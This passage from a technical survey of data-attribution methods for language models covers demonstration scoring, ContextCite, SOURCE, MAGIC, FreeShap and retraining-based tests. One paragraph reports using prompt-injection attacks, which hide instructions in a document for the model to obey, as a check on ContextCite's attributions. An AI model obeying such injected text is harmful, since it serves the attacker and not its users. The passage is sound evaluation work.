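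The pool had 400 candidates, and each appeared in at least 30 prompts on average. Each prompt contained k demonstrations, where k was the largest number that fit in the model's context window, from 10 to 52 depending on the task. That works out to roughly 230 to 1,200 prompts per task, each tested on up to 200 validation queries.

They then compared prompts built from the top fifth of candidates with prompts built from the bottom fifth. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, LLaMA-13B was 16.3 percentage points more accurate with the top-fifth prompts. This is the gap usually quoted, and it is the largest of the 36 they list for four models and nine tasks. The median gap is about 2 points, and six are negative. Three of those six come from a task with only 154 test questions, where chance differences are large. Among seven methods of choosing demonstrations, in-context influence had an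 average rank of 2.96, against 4.37 for random choice.

Every prompt has k demonstrations, so a prompt without i contains another candidate in its place. The score therefore measures the effect of swapping i for another candidate rather than the effect of adding it. Suppose k is 1, accuracy without any demonstration is 0.5, and three candidates raise it to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their influences are 0.15, 0 and −0.15. The third candidate gets a negative score even though it raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6. Up to sampling error, the scores in a pool add up to zero, so a negative score means the candidate is worse than the pool's average. Adding better candidates to the pool would lower its score.

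Chang and Jia independently proposed a simpler score called CondAcc, the average accuracy of the prompts that contain i. With N candidates and an overall average accuracy of A, the two are related by:

in-context influence of i = N/(N − k) × (CondAcc of i − A)

Since N, k and A are the same for every candidate, both scores produce the same ranking. (The last line of the published derivation has a plus sign in front of A where the algebra gives a minus, which doesn't affect the ranking.) In a finite sample, some candidates appear in more prompts than others, so the two rankings can differ slightly.

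### A weight for each position

Averages of this kind ignore where in the prompt a demonstration stood. Chang and Jia also adapted datamodels, the method that fits a linear model to the results of many retrainings. Their version predicts the margin by which the language model prefers the correct label to the best wrong one. For each validation query, it gives every candidate a separate weight w for each position:

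predicted margin = b + w(demonstration in position 1, 1) + … + w(demonstration in position K, K)

With 1,000 candidates and four positions, each query has 4,000 weights plus the constant b. A candidate's final score is the number of its positive weights across all positions and validation queries. In practice, this count worked better than an average of the weights.

These methods require much more computation than in-context influences. The experiments used 40,000 to 100,000 prompts per task, each tested on 50 validation queries per class, for a total of 6 to 10 million evaluations per model and task. The slowest case took over 500 hours on one graphics processor. In preliminary tests, the methods needed at least 10,000 prompts to work well.

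For each task, they kept the 20 highest-scoring candidates and drew random prompts from those. They compared these prompts with ones drawn from the whole pool, across five classification tasks and two models. Average accuracy was 7.7 points higher when CondAcc chose the candidates and 6.3 points higher when the datamodels did. Modelling position therefore did not improve selection overall, perhaps because the final count discards most of what the datamodels learned about it.

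The datamodels predicted the effect of new combinations well, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 between predicted and actual margins on 5,000 unseen prompts per task. But Chang and Jia fine-tuned a separate set of datamodels for each pattern of labels, such as two negatives followed by two positives, because the pattern has a large effect on the output. The correlations therefore show that the effects of demonstrations roughly add up once the label pattern is fixed, but not that one set of weights would work across patterns. The prompts also had only three or four demonstrations, which limits how complicated the interactions could be.

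In another of their experiments, well-chosen demonstrations helped even though they all had the same label. GPT-J's accuracy on film reviews rose from 51.7% with four random negative reviews in the prompt to 72.8% with four negative reviews chosen by the datamodels. *DETAIL*'s regression can't represent such a benefit, but rerunning the model detects it.

### Shapley values for demonstrations

A Shapley value depends on prompts of every length. Twenty demonstrations have 1,048,576 subsets and can form about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ different prompts if order matters, so any practical method has to sample.

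Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *DemoShapley*, sample as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on a validation set with only the task instruction in the prompt.
2. Draw K demonstrations from the pool and put them in random order.
3. Add them to the end of the prompt one at a time, and measure accuracy after each addition.
4. Credit each change in accuracy to the demonstration that has just arrived.
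5. Repeat with new draws, and average each demonstration's credits.

With K = 20 and 200 draws, this requires 4,001 prompts, each tested on the whole validation set. A variant called Beta-DemoShapley gives more weight to short prompts, where adding a demonstration tends to make a bigger difference.

The published pseudocode also leaves changes in accuracy below a threshold out of the average. A demonstration that raises accuracy by 0.1 in one draw and changes nothing in nine others would then score 0.1, whereas averaging all ten draws gives 0.01. This exaggerates the value of demonstrations that rarely affect accuracy.

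Xie and colleagues compared the methods by building prompts from the demonstrations each one scored highest. Averaged over two models (Llama 3 and Mistral) and three tasks, accuracy was 69.0% with DemoShapley, 69.2% with the Beta variant, 66.8% with CondAcc, 65.7% with in-context influence and 61.8% with leave-one-out. The gap between CondAcc and in-context influence shows roughly how noisy these figures are, because in theory the two methods rank demonstrations identically. On one task with Mistral, CondAcc reached 80.3% and in-context influence 76.3%. DemoShapley reached 82.1% on that task, so its lead over CondAcc was smaller than the gap between the two equivalent methods. DemoShapley's average lead over leave-one-out is harder to attribute to chance.

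### What averaging over orders hides

The definition of the Shapley value assumes that each set of players has a single utility. A prompt has no such number, because the same demonstrations can give different accuracy in a different order. Take two demonstrations, P and Q, with these invented accuracies:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.5 |
| P | 0.7 |
| Q | 0.7 |
| P, then Q | 0.9 |
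| Q, then P | 0.5 |

One solution is to define the utility of a set as its average accuracy over all orders, as Chang and Jia do when they relate CondAcc to the Shapley value. The pair then has a utility of 0.7, and P and Q each get a Shapley value of 0.1. Under DemoShapley's procedure, P scores 0 because it raises accuracy by 0.2 when it comes first and lowers it by 0.2 when it comes after Q. Q scores 0.2 because it raises accuracy by 0.2 in either position. In both procedures, the two scores sum to the pair's average gain of 0.2.

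Neither result describes a prompt that anyone would use. When P comes before Q, the demonstrations together raise accuracy by 0.4, and deleting either one lowers it by 0.2. When Q comes before P, they leave accuracy unchanged, and deleting either one raises it by 0.2. Leave-one-out on the actual prompt preserves this difference, since its scores change sign with the order. An average over orders also doesn't distinguish a demonstration with no effect from one like P, whose good and bad effects cancel.

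DemoShapley credits each demonstration when it stands last, directly before the query, although most demonstrations in a finished prompt stand elsewhere. In this respect, the method does not average out the effects of position, although Xie and colleagues describe it as doing so. Nguyen and Wong measured the effect of position by scoring 100 examples from another task at each of four positions, using all 24 orders. For OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, the average size of the influence was about 2 percentage points larger in the last position than in the first, and the scores were also most spread out in the last position. DemoShapley therefore measures each demonstration where it is likely to have the most effect. For a fixed prompt order, it would be better to keep the position-specific weights of a datamodel, or to report the spread of the credits along with their average.

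### ContextCite and longer contexts

A prompt may also contain news articles or search results, split into dozens or hundreds of sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, attribute a response to such sentences, though the method works for any division of the prompt, including into demonstrations:

1. Let the model answer with the full context, and keep its response.
2. Make n altered contexts, dropping each sentence with probability one half.
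3. For each altered context, compute the probability p that the model would give the original response.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts log(p/(1 − p)) from which sentences are present.
5. Use the weight of each sentence as its attribution score.

In symbols:

log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where d is the number of sentences and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not. Because sentences come and go independently, an ordinary least-squares fit with enough samples would give each sentence its average effect over all subsets of the others. That is the Banzhaf score. A duplicated sentence therefore doesn't drop to zero as it does under leave-one-out, because its twin is missing half the time.

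ContextCite uses the lasso instead of ordinary least squares. The lasso minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most weights to exactly zero. ContextCite can therefore fit the weights with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 altered contexts were enough, whereas leave-one-out would need 98. The method assumes that the response depends on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by deleting sentences one at a time, and found that few deletions changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more.

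ContextCite was tested on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. The models were Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Microsoft's smaller Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs per response, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient size and textual similarity on two measures. The first was the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the top-scoring sentences. The second was the linear datamodeling score, computed by deleting sentences instead of training examples. This second measure favours ContextCite somewhat, because it tests predictions on the same sort of random deletions that the method was fitted to. Attention weights came close with Llama 3 but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

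A further test used prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a document for the model to obey. When the attack works, the injected text is known to be the cause, so ContextCite's ranking can be checked against it. On Llama 3, ContextCite ranked the injected text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of 20 handwritten cases and 85% of 22 cases produced by an optimisation algorithm, both below the "more than 95%" given in the paper's main text. At least one of the misses looks correct. ContextCite attributed a refusal to summarise an article to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, and the model refused to summarise that article even without the injected text.

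Scoring single words is harder than scoring sentences. On questions about reports of football games, ContextCite with words as its units still matched or beat the other methods, but its linear datamodeling scores were lower than with sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a response may depend on many words at once, so most weights are no longer zero, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do. The effect of deleting "not", for example, depends on the words around it, so it can't simply be added to the effects of deleting other words. The Shapley values in *TokenShapley* average over such interactions but still give each token a single number, and a passage of 300 tokens has 2³⁰⁰ subsets to average over.

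*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out itself by combining several shortcuts. One scores large blocks of text first, then scores the smaller parts of only the blocks that matter. Another uses a smaller language model as a proxy, either for all the scores or just to discard unpromising passages before the large model scores the rest. Each shortcut has a setting that trades accuracy for speed. The smaller the proxy, the less its scores agree with those of the model that gave the answer, so part of the speedup comes from explaining a different model.

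### Placing training data in a prompt

The same technique can run in the other direction, using a prompt to estimate the value of training data. In-context probing puts a single training text z in front of a query and measures how much the model's prediction improves:

probing score of z = loss on the query alone − loss on the query after z

*On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* (2024) compares such scores with influence functions and with the effect of one training step on z. The probing scores correlate well with gradient-based attribution when the queries resemble the training data in both task type and content.

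One possible explanation is that a demonstration acts like a small training step. The fall in loss would then be close to the gradient product that TracIn adds up, but the evidence that pretrained models learn in context this way is weak. A simpler explanation is that both scores are higher for texts similar to the query. A text with the same topic and format as the query will usually lower the query's loss, whether the model trains on it or has it in the prompt. This would also explain why the agreement depends on similarity. If this explanation is right, probing can help find relevant training data, but it is a poor guide to influence that doesn't depend on similarity.

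Probing requires no gradients, but it requires a separate run for every pair of text and query, so 10,000 texts and 100 queries take a million runs. A gradient method needs only 10,100 gradients, one for each text and one for each query, and then compares them. Probing therefore saves computation mainly when there are few queries.

*Fast Training Dataset Attribution via In-Context Learning* (2024) estimates how much a whole dataset contributed to a model's outputs. It assumes that putting a dataset in the prompt changes the output less if the model has already trained on that dataset. A small change therefore indicates past influence, whereas in probing it indicates low value. The two readings are compatible, since a text can add little because the model has already learned it. But an irrelevant text also leaves the output unchanged, so the method depends on retrieving passages relevant to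 the question. The paper's second approach, based on a mixture model, was more robust to noisy retrieval.

### What a shortened prompt shows

If deleting a passage makes a response much less likely, the response depended on that passage, given everything else in the prompt. Few attribution methods give such a definite result, but it doesn't show that the passage supports the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers wrongly because it misreads a sentence. That sentence is the correct attribution, even though it doesn't support the answer.

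A small change is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the passage, or it may have used the passage when it was there and relied on the same information from elsewhere in the prompt or from pretraining when it was removed. Earlier sentences of the response can also supply the information. When ContextCite scores the third sentence of an answer, it keeps the first two in place. If they already state the fact in question, the passage it came from will seem to matter less than it did.

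Deleting sentences can also produce text unlike what the model would normally be given. Suppose a context reads "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won two Nobel Prizes." Without the first sentence, "She" refers to nobody. An answer about Curie's prizes becomes less likely, so the method credits the sentence about her birthplace. ContextCite drops about half of the sentences each time, so most of its altered contexts have many such gaps, and its weights describe how the model behaves on fragments. Leave-one-out stays closer to the original text but misses information that the text repeats. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention replacing deleted text with a placeholder instead, but a context full of placeholders is hardly more natural.

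This problem is smaller for demonstrations, because each is complete in itself and a prompt with 19 of them is as ordinary as one with 20. Removing one still changes the number of demonstrations, their positions and the balance of labels. Replacing it with another demonstration that has the same label keeps all three constant. The score then depends on which replacement is used, so it is best to average over several.

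## Tests against retrained models

Suppose an attribution score implies that a model's loss on a query would have been 0.02 higher without a certain training example. Researchers can test this prediction by retraining the model without the example and measuring the loss. Practical tasks, such as finding wrong labels, give less direct evidence of whether such predictions are accurate. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, are uncertain whether a method that gets better at predicting retraining will also get better at such tasks.

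Testing attribution methods directly requires training many models. To compute linear datamodeling scores, Bae, Lin and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of the training data for each task and trained between 5 and 100 models on each subset to average out the randomness between training runs. For one task with BERT or GPT-2, this required 500 fine-tuned models. They also removed the training examples that a method ranked highest for one test input, retrained, and checked whether the model now got that input wrong. With 100 inputs, six group sizes and three runs for each, this takes up to 1,800 models. Models trained on random subsets can be reused to test any attribution method, but the removal test needs new models for each method because the removed examples depend on its rankings.

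### FreeShap against real fine-tuning

Checking Shapley values takes even more computation, because without truncation, 100 random orders of 500 examples require 50,000 fine-tuning runs. Wang and colleagues therefore checked FreeShap on a small scale. They drew 500 training examples from each of four datasets, estimated reference Shapley values by fine-tuning BERT, and compared the scores of 50 examples. They ran three trials and also tested gradient Shapley, an older shortcut that trains for a single pass through the data. The table shows the average correlations with the reference values.

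| Task | FreeShap, Pearson | FreeShap, rank | Gradient Shapley, Pearson | Gradient Shapley, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Entailment between sentences (RTE) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

FreeShap does better on every task, and Wang and colleagues report that its correlations held up with 1,000 training examples. But with a correlation of 0.57, a straight line through FreeShap's scores accounts for only about a third of the variation in the reference values (0.57² ≈ 0.32). If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the two methods would rank about 31% of pairs of examples in opposite orders. Some of this disagreement is probably noise in the reference, which is estimated from random orders. The rest comes from replacing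 fine-tuning with kernel regression, and the correlation alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

Correlation also doesn't depend on where zero lies. Adding 0.01 to every FreeShap score would leave all of these figures unchanged, but it could change some examples' classification from harmful to helpful. The test therefore supports FreeShap's ranking of examples more than the sign of any one score. It also covers only a small classifier with a small training set, so it is weak evidence about Llama 2, to which Wang and colleagues applied the same method.

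### Following the training run

Influence functions start from the finished model and assume that it sits at a minimum. Unrolling instead follows an example's effect through the training run. If one step leaves out example z, the parameters after that step differ slightly from what they would have been. Each later step then changes this difference, by an amount that depends on the curvature of the loss:

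change in the final parameters ≈ sum over the steps k that used z of (η/B) × (I − ηH_T₋₁) … (I − ηH_k₊₁) g_k

Here η is the learning rate, B the batch size, T the number of steps, g_k the gradient of z's loss at step k, I the identity matrix, and each H the Hessian for one later batch. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each step multiplies the difference by 0.8, so 11% of it remains after 10 steps and almost nothing after 50. With a curvature of 0.01, 95% remains after 50 steps. An example's effect therefore depends on which parameters it moved and when the model trained on it, but an influence function does not account for the timing.

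Unrolling can match the results of retraining more closely because it doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum of the loss, and it can handle early stopping or several stages of training. But the exact calculation needs the parameters from every training step. According to Bae, Lin and colleagues, the largest model anyone had applied it to by 2024 had about 300,000 parameters.

Their own method, SOURCE, makes the calculation cheaper by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each. For a segment of K steps, a direction with curvature σ then gets the factor

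(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

where an influence function would have 1/σ. Take 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. For a curvature of 2, both expressions give 0.5. For a curvature of 0.01, SOURCE gives 9.5 and the influence function 100, because the influence function assumes that training continues until the parameter has moved all the way. Damping of 1/(ηK), here 0.1, would bring the influence function down to 9.1. SOURCE thus gives a reason for damping and a formula for its size, which users of influence functions otherwise have to choose by hand.

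Bae, Lin and colleagues ran SOURCE with six saved checkpoints, which took about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same EK-FAC curvature. With checkpoints from one training run, SOURCE had higher linear datamodeling scores than RepSim, TracIn, TRAK and influence functions across regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling. When every method's scores were averaged over ten runs, another method outscored SOURCE on only one task, in image classification. SOURCE's advantage was clearest for models trained only briefly or on two datasets in succession. Influence functions did worse than TracIn on the briefly trained models but better on those trained for longer. The largest model tested was GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters.

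### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative through the whole training run without SOURCE's approximations:

1. Train the model once, keeping a record of the data order and enough saved states to reconstruct every step.
2. Compute the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters.
3. Go back one step. Work out how the weight of each example in that batch affected the loss, and convert the gradient into one for the parameters before the step.
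4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each example's contributions.

The result, called a metagradient, has one entry for each training example. The predicted loss after removing a group is the original loss minus the sum of the group's entries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one metagradient per query is enough to predict the loss for every possible subset. Although the derivative is exact, the prediction is approximate because it relies on linear extrapolation, as influence functions do.

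MAGIC estimates how one particular model would have turned out if some of its training data had been missing from the start. In-Run Data Shapley also concerns one particular model instead of an average over new training runs, but it does not estimate the result of retraining without the data. When the starting parameters and data order are fixed, all the variation between retrained models comes from the data, so a method can in principle predict it perfectly.

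Ilyas and Engstrom removed random groups containing 1% of the training examples and compared the predicted losses with those of retrained models. MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions. The existing methods TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions reached about 0.25 at best on the image classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss well, while the other two were wrong by more than a factor of ten. MAGIC's scores fell as the share of examples removed grew towards 20%, because its linear approximation has to extend further.

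These figures aren't directly comparable to SOURCE's results, most of which come from removing half the data and averaging over several runs. The Gemma experiment also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

MAGIC takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as a training run for each query. One query on the image task took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But their computing time hardly grows with more queries, while MAGIC's grows in proportion. Explaining 100 outputs with MAGIC takes as much computation as 300 to 500 training runs, enough to retrain the model on several hundred subsets of the training data instead.

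MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to the data, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Standard training often doesn't behave this way, so developers may have to alter it. Ilyas and Engstrom found that first running a few hundred ordinary training steps was enough to make the rest of the run smooth, but MAGIC then can't score the data used in those steps.

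### Where trajectory scores go wrong

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, separately measured the errors in unrolled scores that come from using a formula that doesn't match the real training procedure, from approximating the response by a straight line, and from numerical differences between computers. They compared the scores with the change in loss after leaving one example out of one training step and rerunning the rest of the training.

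The largest mismatch was in the optimiser. Like the original In-Run Data Shapley, existing formulas assume SGD, but these experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam. Removing an example affects AdamW's running averages of past gradients as well as the parameters, and Deng and colleagues derived a formula that tracks both. The table shows rank correlations with the reference at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

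| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
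| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula did better in every case. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 10% to over 300%, but percentages are a poor guide to how useful the scores are. The largest improvement in the detailed results, 500%, is a rise in correlation from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still nearly useless. The improvement for GPT-2 is smaller in percentage terms but matters far more to someone using the scores.

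In the simple network, most of the error that remained after correcting the optimiser came from the straight-line estimate of how the parameters would change. This error grew with the learning rate, because larger steps make the straight line less accurate, and with the number of training steps after the removal, because the errors accumulate. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual size of the errors, so they could help users decide which scores to distrust.

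For choosing training data, they advise matching the formula to the optimiser and looking only a limited number of steps ahead, though further when the learning rate is low. Someone explaining a finished model has less freedom because the learning rate and length of its training run are already fixed, and a lower rate or a shorter run would have produced a different model.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

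Even an accurate ranking may not give developers much control over a model. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with written responses. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

They used EK-FAC influence functions to score every training example by its effect on the probability of abstaining responses to 300 questions. From each end of the ranking they took 2.5% of the training data. One of the supposedly helpful examples was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a response that declined to give one. They then retrained four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, after making one of these changes to the selected examples:

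- deleting them
- doubling their weight
- keeping the instructions but replacing the responses with ones that abstain
- keeping the instructions but replacing the responses with ones that answer

Each retraining run started from the same base model and used the same data order. For comparison, Luo and colleagues made the same changes to random sets of examples.

Deletion and upweighting had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent relation between the weight and how much the models abstained. Rewriting the responses shifted the models' behaviour in both intended directions, and by much more than rewriting random examples did. The pattern was similar for refusals of unsafe requests.

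When deletion has little effect, the score may be wrong. EK-FAC scores approximate the proximal Bregman response function, which can differ greatly from the result of retraining. The score may also correctly predict the effect of slightly changing an example's weight, but not the effect of removing the example entirely. Other examples may teach the same behaviour, or the base model may already abstain for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. The scores and the test may also disagree because the scores concern the probability of particular responses, while the test counted how often the model abstained.

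Giving an example a new response changes its gradient, so the rewriting experiment measures the effect of new training data, a distinction Luo and colleagues make themselves. Its success therefore doesn't validate the original scores as counterfactual claims. The comparison with random examples does show that the ranking found good places to put new responses, perhaps because the selected instructions resembled the test questions. Developers can use this to change a model's behaviour. But the comparison doesn't establish that the original examples caused the model to abstain, and the weak effect of deleting them is evidence against that claim.

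### Single removals and group removals

Removing a single example is a poor test because training noise tends to hide the effect. Bae, Lin and colleagues found that every method's linear datamodeling score dropped sharply when each subset left out just one example. Researchers therefore remove groups of examples and compare the results with the sums of the individual scores. This comparison can make good individual scores look bad when the effects don't add up, as with the duplicates A and A′.

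The constant model used earlier for influence functions shows how large the gap can be. Trained on 1, 2, 6 and 6, it predicts their mean, 3.75. Removing one 6 lowers the prediction to 3, a fall of 0.75. Adding up the two individual effects gives a fall of 1.5 for both, but removing both actually lowers the prediction to 1.5, a fall of 2.25. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call this amplification. For c identical examples in a linear regression, they prove that

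effect of removing all c copies = c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) × effect of removing one

where h is the leverage of each copy. In the example, c is 2 and h is 1/4, so the joint effect is three times the single one. With four copies and a leverage of 0.2, it would be 16 times as large. These are exact leave-one-out effects, so the failure has nothing to do with the errors of influence functions.

Removing one example can also reverse the effect of removing another. The same model trained on 1, 4 and 6 predicts 3.67. Removing 4 lowers the prediction to 3.5, but if 1 has already been removed, the prediction is 5, and removing 4 raises it to 6. Someone trying to raise the prediction as much as possible by removing two examples would never choose 4 from its individual score, although 1 and 4 are the right pair. Hu and colleagues also describe cancellation, in which removing either of two examples raises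 the output, but removing both raises it less than removing only one of them.

An adaptive search solves part of the problem. It removes the most influential example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again, and repeats. In the case above, it removes example 1 and then finds example 4. Hu and colleagues tried this on a regression, a logistic classifier and a small neural network, and the groups it found were more influential than those from a single ranking at every group size they tested. However, it needs a new fit after each removal and can't undo its first choice. It can also miss a cluster of near-duplicates, because each may look unimportant until the others are removed.

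Random removals rarely expose these interactions. If a test drops 1% of the training data at random, the chance of dropping both copies of a duplicated text is about 1 in 10,000, and the chance of dropping all five copies of a text is about 1 in 10 billion. MAGIC could therefore make large errors on groups of similar texts despite its score of 0.97. Such groups matter when, for example, a publisher asks what a model would be like without any of the publisher's articles. Hu and colleagues question whether a higher linear datamodeling score means that a method is better or only that it fits the assumption of additive effects.

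In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic written in four formats, and used MAGIC to score blocks of 512 tokens. When they removed all the worked examples from a later stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same number of random blocks. Adding up the scores would have suggested that this format made little difference, because worked examples were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks and their average score was close to zero. The scores covered only 100 training steps and the deletion lasted for eight passes through the data, so interactions between blocks may not explain the whole difference between the summed scores and the result. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so removing them may have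 taken away the format as well as the arithmetic.

### Accurate scores that explain little

Attribution scores can predict the results of retraining without helping a reader understand why a model produced an output. Suppose 10,000 training examples each lower the loss on a query by about 0.0001. A method could estimate all of these effects correctly and get a perfect linear datamodeling score. But the ten highest-ranked texts would account for only about 0.1% of the total effect, and they might have nothing visible in common with the query or each other. The correct explanation would be that no small set of texts was responsible, but a reader shown only the top ten could not tell.

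Even when a few examples have large effects, their scores don't show what the model learned from them. The request about Alice from Wonderland seems to explain abstention because a reader can see what it has in common with an unanswerable question, but retraining doesn't test that interpretation.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Most of the successful tests involve small models or short fine-tuning runs at low learning rates, the same conditions that kept errors small in the experiments of Deng and colleagues. Pretraining takes far more steps and changes the parameters much more. When Lee and colleagues ran MAGIC over the full training of a model with 86 million parameters, nearly 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. The metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at every step. Over 30,518 steps, even the lower rate multiplies it by about 10⁵³, while a standard 32-bit floating-point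 number can only reach about 10³⁸.

Capping the metagradient's size as it was propagated back through training made every attribution score finite, but the linear datamodeling scores were only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. With models retrained on 12 subsets in each run, neither result was distinguishable from chance.

Shorter stretches worked much better. On a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues scored four windows of 100 steps each, and the median linear datamodeling score was at least 0.86 in every window. On the smaller model, extending the window to 400 steps reduced the score to −0.08, but Lee and colleagues also used smaller batches in the longer windows, so length may not be the only cause. A window's scores also apply only to the model at the end of that window, so they don't measure how a text from early in pretraining affected the finished model.

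## Tests that remove, relabel or reorder examples

Many papers test attribution scores by ranking the examples by score, removing or corrupting those at one end of the ranking, retraining the model or rerunning the prompt, and measuring accuracy. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall faster when the top-ranked examples are removed than when random ones are, and it should fall more slowly or even rise when the bottom-ranked ones are removed. A method can pass with scores of the wrong size, or even the wrong sign, as long as their order is roughly right.

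### Removing training examples in steps

Wang and colleagues used this design to compare FreeShap, their kernel-based estimate of Shapley values, with influence functions, TracIn and representer points. The representer point method expresses a prediction as a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on four classification datasets, removed 10% of the training examples at a time, and retrained on the rest. Accuracy fell faster with FreeShap's ranking than with the others when they removed the highest-scoring examples first, and more slowly when they removed the lowest-scoring examples first. In the second case, accuracy with FreeShap initially rose on every dataset except SST-2, which consists of film reviews.

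A larger test with 25,000 SST-2 examples gave a similar result when removing the highest-scoring examples. When removing the lowest-scoring examples, FreeShap did about as well as the other methods, because the task was easy enough that even random removal did little harm.

Removing examples in large groups favours Shapley values. In the earlier example with the duplicates A and A′ and a different example B, leave-one-out ranks B first, because each copy of A scores zero. The Shapley value ranks both copies above B. Removing the highest scores first gives these accuracies:

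| Examples removed | Shapley ranking | Leave-one-out ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One | 0.9 (without A) | 0.8 (without B) |
| Two | 0.6 (without A and A′) | 0.8 (without B and A) |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Leave-one-out correctly identifies the single example whose removal does the most damage, but removing examples in Shapley order does more damage by the second step. Wang and colleagues class all three rival methods as forms of leave-one-out, so removing examples in steps of 10% tests them on something they weren't designed to measure. FreeShap's lead is good evidence that it finds groups of examples the model depends on, but weaker evidence about the effect of any single example.

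The removal test is also somewhat circular, because it measures accuracy on the same test set that produced the scores. Wang and colleagues describe it as an analytical check and use held-out data to test how well the scores work for selecting training data in practice. On held-out film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, removing the lowest-scoring 2% to 10% of the training data lowered BERT's accuracy at every step, by 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Random removal lowered it by 0.5 to 1.9 points. In the first test, removing low-scoring examples had improved accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes. Some of that improvement may apply only to the reviews used for scoring, although the first test also removed much larger shares of the data.

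### Choosing which examples to keep

The reverse test starts with no training data and adds the highest-scoring examples. The table shows how much BERT's held-out accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes rose above its accuracy without fine-tuning.

| Share of data used | FreeShap | TracIn | Influence functions | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1951 | 0.1370 | 0.0272 | 0.1970 |
| 4% | 0.2111 | 0.1904 | 0.0647 | 0.1951 |
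| 6% | 0.2148 | 0.2008 | 0.0393 | 0.2073 |
| 8% | 0.2167 | 0.1548 | 0.0647 | 0.2017 |
| 10% | 0.2223 | 0.1970 | 0.0750 | 0.1529 |

Random choice does slightly better than FreeShap at 2%, but FreeShap leads from 4% onwards. Its largest lead, 6.9 points at 10%, comes mostly from a drop in the score for random choice. The drop is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason for a larger random sample to train a worse model. If random choice had scored the same at 10% as it did at 8%, the lead would have been about 2 points.

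The results for Llama 2 are more convincing because the random baseline rises steadily and FreeShap beats it at all five sizes, by 1.8 to 5.1 points. The influence function's choices lowered Llama 2's accuracy by exactly 0.0038 at every size. This suggests the model gave almost the same answers each time, whatever it had trained on.

Other studies have found that selecting data by Shapley value is no better than choosing at random. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains why this can happen. Suppose someone wants to keep two of the three examples A, A′ and B, whose Shapley values are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.1. The top two are the duplicates, A and A′, which together give an accuracy of 0.8. Either duplicate paired with B gives 0.9, so a random pair has an average accuracy of 0.87. The Shapley ranking therefore selects the worst pair here, even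 though the same ranking did more damage in the removal test.

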